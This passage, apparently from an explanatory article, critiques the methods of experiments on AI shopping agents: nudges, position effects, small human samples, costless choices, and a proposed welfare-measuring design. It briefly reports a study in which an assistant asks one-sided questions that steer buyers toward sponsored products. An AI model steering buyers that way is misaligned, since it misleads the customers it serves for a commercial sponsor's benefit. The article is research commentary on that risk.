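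The measure also ignores the direction of each effect. A 35-point preference for the second product counts the same as a 35-point preference for the first, so random errors can't cancel out. A group that ignored all four features would still score above zero, so some of the people's 7 points is probably noise.

### A thousand runs of one model

Running GPT-5 1,500 times is like asking one shopper 1,500 questions, which gives a precise picture of that shopper but little information about anyone else. The runs can also be nearly identical. ABxLab set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1 where possible, and at that setting a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at a temperature of 1.

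The number of different models tested matters more than the number of runs when making a claim about models in general. ABxLab included 17 models, which is a lot for this kind of study, but ten came from OpenAI. The average effect of a nudge was about 15 points across all 17 models and about 20 points across the leading models from each of the five developers. An average weighted by how many purchases each model makes for real users would be more useful, but would require data on how much people shop with each one.

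Even a result that holds for two models may be less general than it looks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested one-sided questions about products in 40 cases, but these covered only 20 combinations of products and preferences, each used twice with a different sponsor. Every product category also used the same template, in which one product was better on one feature, the other on a second, and they tied on a third.

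A second model made the same recommendation as the first from all 120 saved pairs of questions and answers. This is good evidence that the recommendation didn't depend on which of the two models made it. But the second model didn't write its own questions or consider new products, so it didn't independently replicate the experiment. The paper notes this limit and states that its margins of error don't apply to real shoppers or other catalogues.

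### Only thirty people

The usual problem in experiments with people is too few participants. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 500 choices, and about half the choices in each group go to a particular product. The 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 percentage points. If the researchers observe a difference of 10 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16.

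That calculation treats every choice as independent, but each ABxLab participant made 50. Suppose three of the 30 people always follow the added sentence and the other 27 ignore it. The average effect is 10 points. Another 30 people from the same population might easily include one such person, or five, which would make the average effect about 3 points or 17.

The published results suggest that the real margins are wider than 6 points. The nudge effect on people was 9.9 points, significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, which implies a margin between 7.5 and 9.9 points. The price effect was 9.4 points and wasn't significant, so its margin must be at least 9.4 points, and the true effect could be 19 points or more. That would be larger than o3's estimated effect of 15 points and not far below GPT-5's 25.

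The data can't show that o3 is more sensitive to price than people. But ratings had an effect of more than 30 points on most of the models, compared with 5 on people, so a larger human sample would probably still show a gap in sensitivity to ratings.

Testing more people wouldn't produce a human baseline that applies to every experiment, either. People in ABxLab had an order effect of only 4 points, but Cherep and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured the first of two options by around 30%, and note that human order effects vary in size and direction between designs. A model with an order effect of 15 points may therefore do better or worse than people, depending on which human experiment provides the baseline.

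### Choices that cost nothing

The ABxLab participants chose between products in a simulated shop and didn't receive what they chose. People with nothing at stake may click carelessly, which makes them look less sensitive to things like price than they would be in a real shop. If a third of the choices are random clicks, a true price effect of 15 percentage points shows up as 10.

This could exaggerate the difference between people and models. A model doesn't get bored on the fortieth pair, and it doesn't own the headphones even when the purchase is real. The user is the one who gains or loses from the purchase, so an experiment with real stakes has to deliver the product to someone. The e-book experiments did this for the human participants.

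Even those experiments differed from ordinary shopping in what the model was told. Salvi and colleagues report in their appendix that the neutral chatbot's instructions described the setting as "a controlled experimental online shopping environment" and explained what the experiment was for. A commercial chatbot wouldn't normally get that information. The researchers could easily have left it out, and nobody knows whether it changed the model's behaviour.

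In ABxLab, a trial ended when the agent put either product in the cart or after ten actions, whereas real shoppers can leave without buying anything. Suppose someone dislikes both lamps but picks the "best seller" because they have to pick one. The experiment would count this as a successful nudge, even though the same person would have left a real shop without a lamp. A choice between two products can show that a sentence shifts purchases from one to the other, but not whether it makes people buy something they otherwise wouldn't have bought.

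ABxLab used pairs of products with similar prices and ratings, and left out products that required choosing a size or colour and titles containing phrases such as "top-rated". These choices help isolate the effect of one sentence. But nudges probably matter most when two products are close, so the results may overstate their effect on shopping as a whole. The results are more relevant to the last step of a purchase, when a shopper has narrowed the options to two similar products. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their design improves control but reduces realism, and caution against using it to predict effects on markets.

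People and agents also did the task differently. The agents opened product pages in browser tabs and could scroll down for more text. The people used a separate interface built for choosing between two products, and wrote a short reason for each decision. Giving a reason may have made some people pay more attention to features that are easy to defend, such as price, or less to a sales slogan. Some of the difference between people and models might disappear if both used the same pages.

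### Was the buyer better off?

Most of these experiments record what a model bought but not whether anyone benefited. As with the hiker's and runner's watches, the purchase alone doesn't show whether it suited the buyer. An example in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows that the conversation may not either. The assistant compares two pairs of headphones:

| | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Third feature |
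|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Pair B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The assistant asks two buyers whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both answer "comfort", and the recommender chooses pair B for both. But the first buyer cares far more about the third feature than about comfort, while the second cares most about comfort. On the paper's scale, pair B is worth 0.525 to the first buyer and pair A is worth 0.760. For the second buyer, pair B is worth 0.801 and pair A 0.530.

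The researcher could tell which buyer got the wrong headphones only because the buyers' preferences were invented for the experiment. The paper states that its results don't measure the welfare of real consumers.

Having another model grade the recommendations doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, an AI judge read 20 conversations in which the assistant had asked a one-sided question, and rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with the customer's answer. Five of those recommendations were worse for the customer than the best choice by more than 0.05 on the paper's scale. On a separate measure, the judge did flag that the questions had left out the important trade-off. A judge that reads the whole conversation can therefore help find suspicious cases, but it has no access to what the customer wanted.

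Visa's benchmark comes closer to measuring whether a purchase suits the buyer, because it compares the model's decision with a list of needs. But the buyer is another AI agent, so nobody uses the television. According to Roberts, the five most expensive models averaged a 67% success rate and the five cheapest averaged 50%. Whether the extra 17 percentage points justify the higher price depends on how serious a failure is. A buyer who gets the wrong television might lose an afternoon and pay a return fee, while one whose television lacks a minor feature might lose almost nothing.

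### Which model, and when?

An AI recommendation can depend on the model, the prompt, the order of the options, the reviews, and any information saved from earlier conversations. Most experiments hold several of these fixed. Three versions of each would give 243 combinations, and a product badge's effect under one combination might not predict its effect under the others.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that commercial chatbots given the same request differed in which products they recommended and how decisively, both between systems and between repeated observations. When recommending products, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of responses, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. A shopper may follow "I'd buy this one" more readily than a list of alternatives, so two systems that recommend the same phone could still affect purchases differently.

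According to the audit, one response isn't enough to show how a system behaves. If a chatbot recommends one phone 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a journalist who asks once has a 30% chance of reporting the less common answer as the chatbot's choice. About 100 answers would be enough to estimate each phone's share to within 10 percentage points, as long as the system didn't change during the test.

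*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* also recommends testing both APIs, through which other software sends requests to a model, and the apps that consumers use. The two can expose different information, so an experiment that uses an API may describe the underlying model well but miss the effect of the app's own instructions, search tools or memory of past conversations.

These differences make most claims about models in general too broad. In ABxLab, the nudge effect was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and less than one point for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so even the claim that Claude models follow nudges would be wrong for one of the two. A broad claim is more convincing if it holds for several developers' models, with different prompts and products. The claim that position can affect a model's choice meets that standard, but the claim that models prefer the first product doesn't.

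Results also go out of date. The newest OpenAI model in ABxLab was GPT-5, but by September 2026 *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* was using GPT-6 Sol. In ACES, the effect of position changed between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash within weeks. Old results are therefore weak evidence about what a current shopping agent will do, whether they make models look good or bad. They can still show that a problem is possible and worth checking for, and they remain relevant where a shop keeps using an old model because it is cheap.

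Once a developer retires a model, other researchers can no longer run new trials on it. Even before then, an experiment can be hard to repeat exactly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that its researcher couldn't control the randomness in the models' answers and that new runs might differ. Saved answers let others check the calculations, but not whether new trials would give the same results.

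### A better experiment

Researchers could extend the matched test of persuasion described earlier to measure how much buyers value what they get. Suppose 1,200 people each want a pair of headphones and have $100 to spend. Before shopping, they answer questions about what they would pay for longer battery life, lower weight and better sound. Each person then chooses from a set of product pages. A model and a human assistant each receive that person's answers and request, then choose from the same pages. Any of the three can also buy nothing.

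A random draw decides whose choice each buyer receives. About 400 people get their own choice, 400 get the model's and 400 get a human assistant's, and everyone keeps the money left over. The human assistant is important because people know their own tastes better than any description can convey. If the model does worse than the buyers but better than the assistants, the description may be the main problem.

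Asking about preferences beforehand can miss some of what buyers care about. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that first-time buyers rarely know all the features that will matter to them until they see real options. Someone who has never owned wireless headphones, for example, may not think to mention how tightly they grip. The researchers could test this by letting half the participants browse a few products before answering, then checking whether the model buys better headphones for that half.

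Researchers should also ask people some of the questions again a week later. *Beyond expert users* simulates users who never forget or change a preference once they have formed it, but acknowledges that real preferences may be less stable. If people give the same answer only 80% of the time, we shouldn't expect a model to predict their answers perfectly.

After a month of use, the researchers could ask each person for the lowest price at which they would sell the headphones back. They would then draw an offer at random and buy the headphones for that amount if it was at least the person's answer. This gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who wants at least $30 could miss a $40 offer by saying $50, or have to sell for $20 by saying $10. Adding the unspent money to each person's answer gives a dollar value for how well the purchase turned out.

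If these values typically vary by about $20 around their average, the difference between two groups of 400 people would have a margin of error of roughly $3. With 30 people per group, the margin would be about $10, which is probably too wide to be useful. The results could still be biased because people may recognize the headphones they chose and value them more for that reason. Comparing the model with the human assistant mostly avoids this bias, as long as buyers don't know which of the two did the shopping.

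Delivering 1,200 pairs of headphones at $50 each would cost about $60,000. Testing more prompts is much cheaper, since a model can choose for all 1,200 people again without anyone receiving a product. The researchers could word each request in five ways, rotate the order of the products, and repeat each version several times. They could estimate how often the wording alone changes which headphones a buyer gets. New product descriptions would reduce the risk that a model recalls a published experiment, and adding products such as kettles and winter coats would show whether the results apply beyond headphones.

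Repeating all of this for every new model would be expensive and may be unnecessary. If the answers people gave before shopping predict how much they value their headphones a month later, researchers can use those answers to score the choices of later models. They would need new deliveries only occasionally, to check that the predictions still worked. The ACES team has released its shop as open-source software, according to Columbia Business School, so other researchers could adapt it to rerun the model's part of the experiment.
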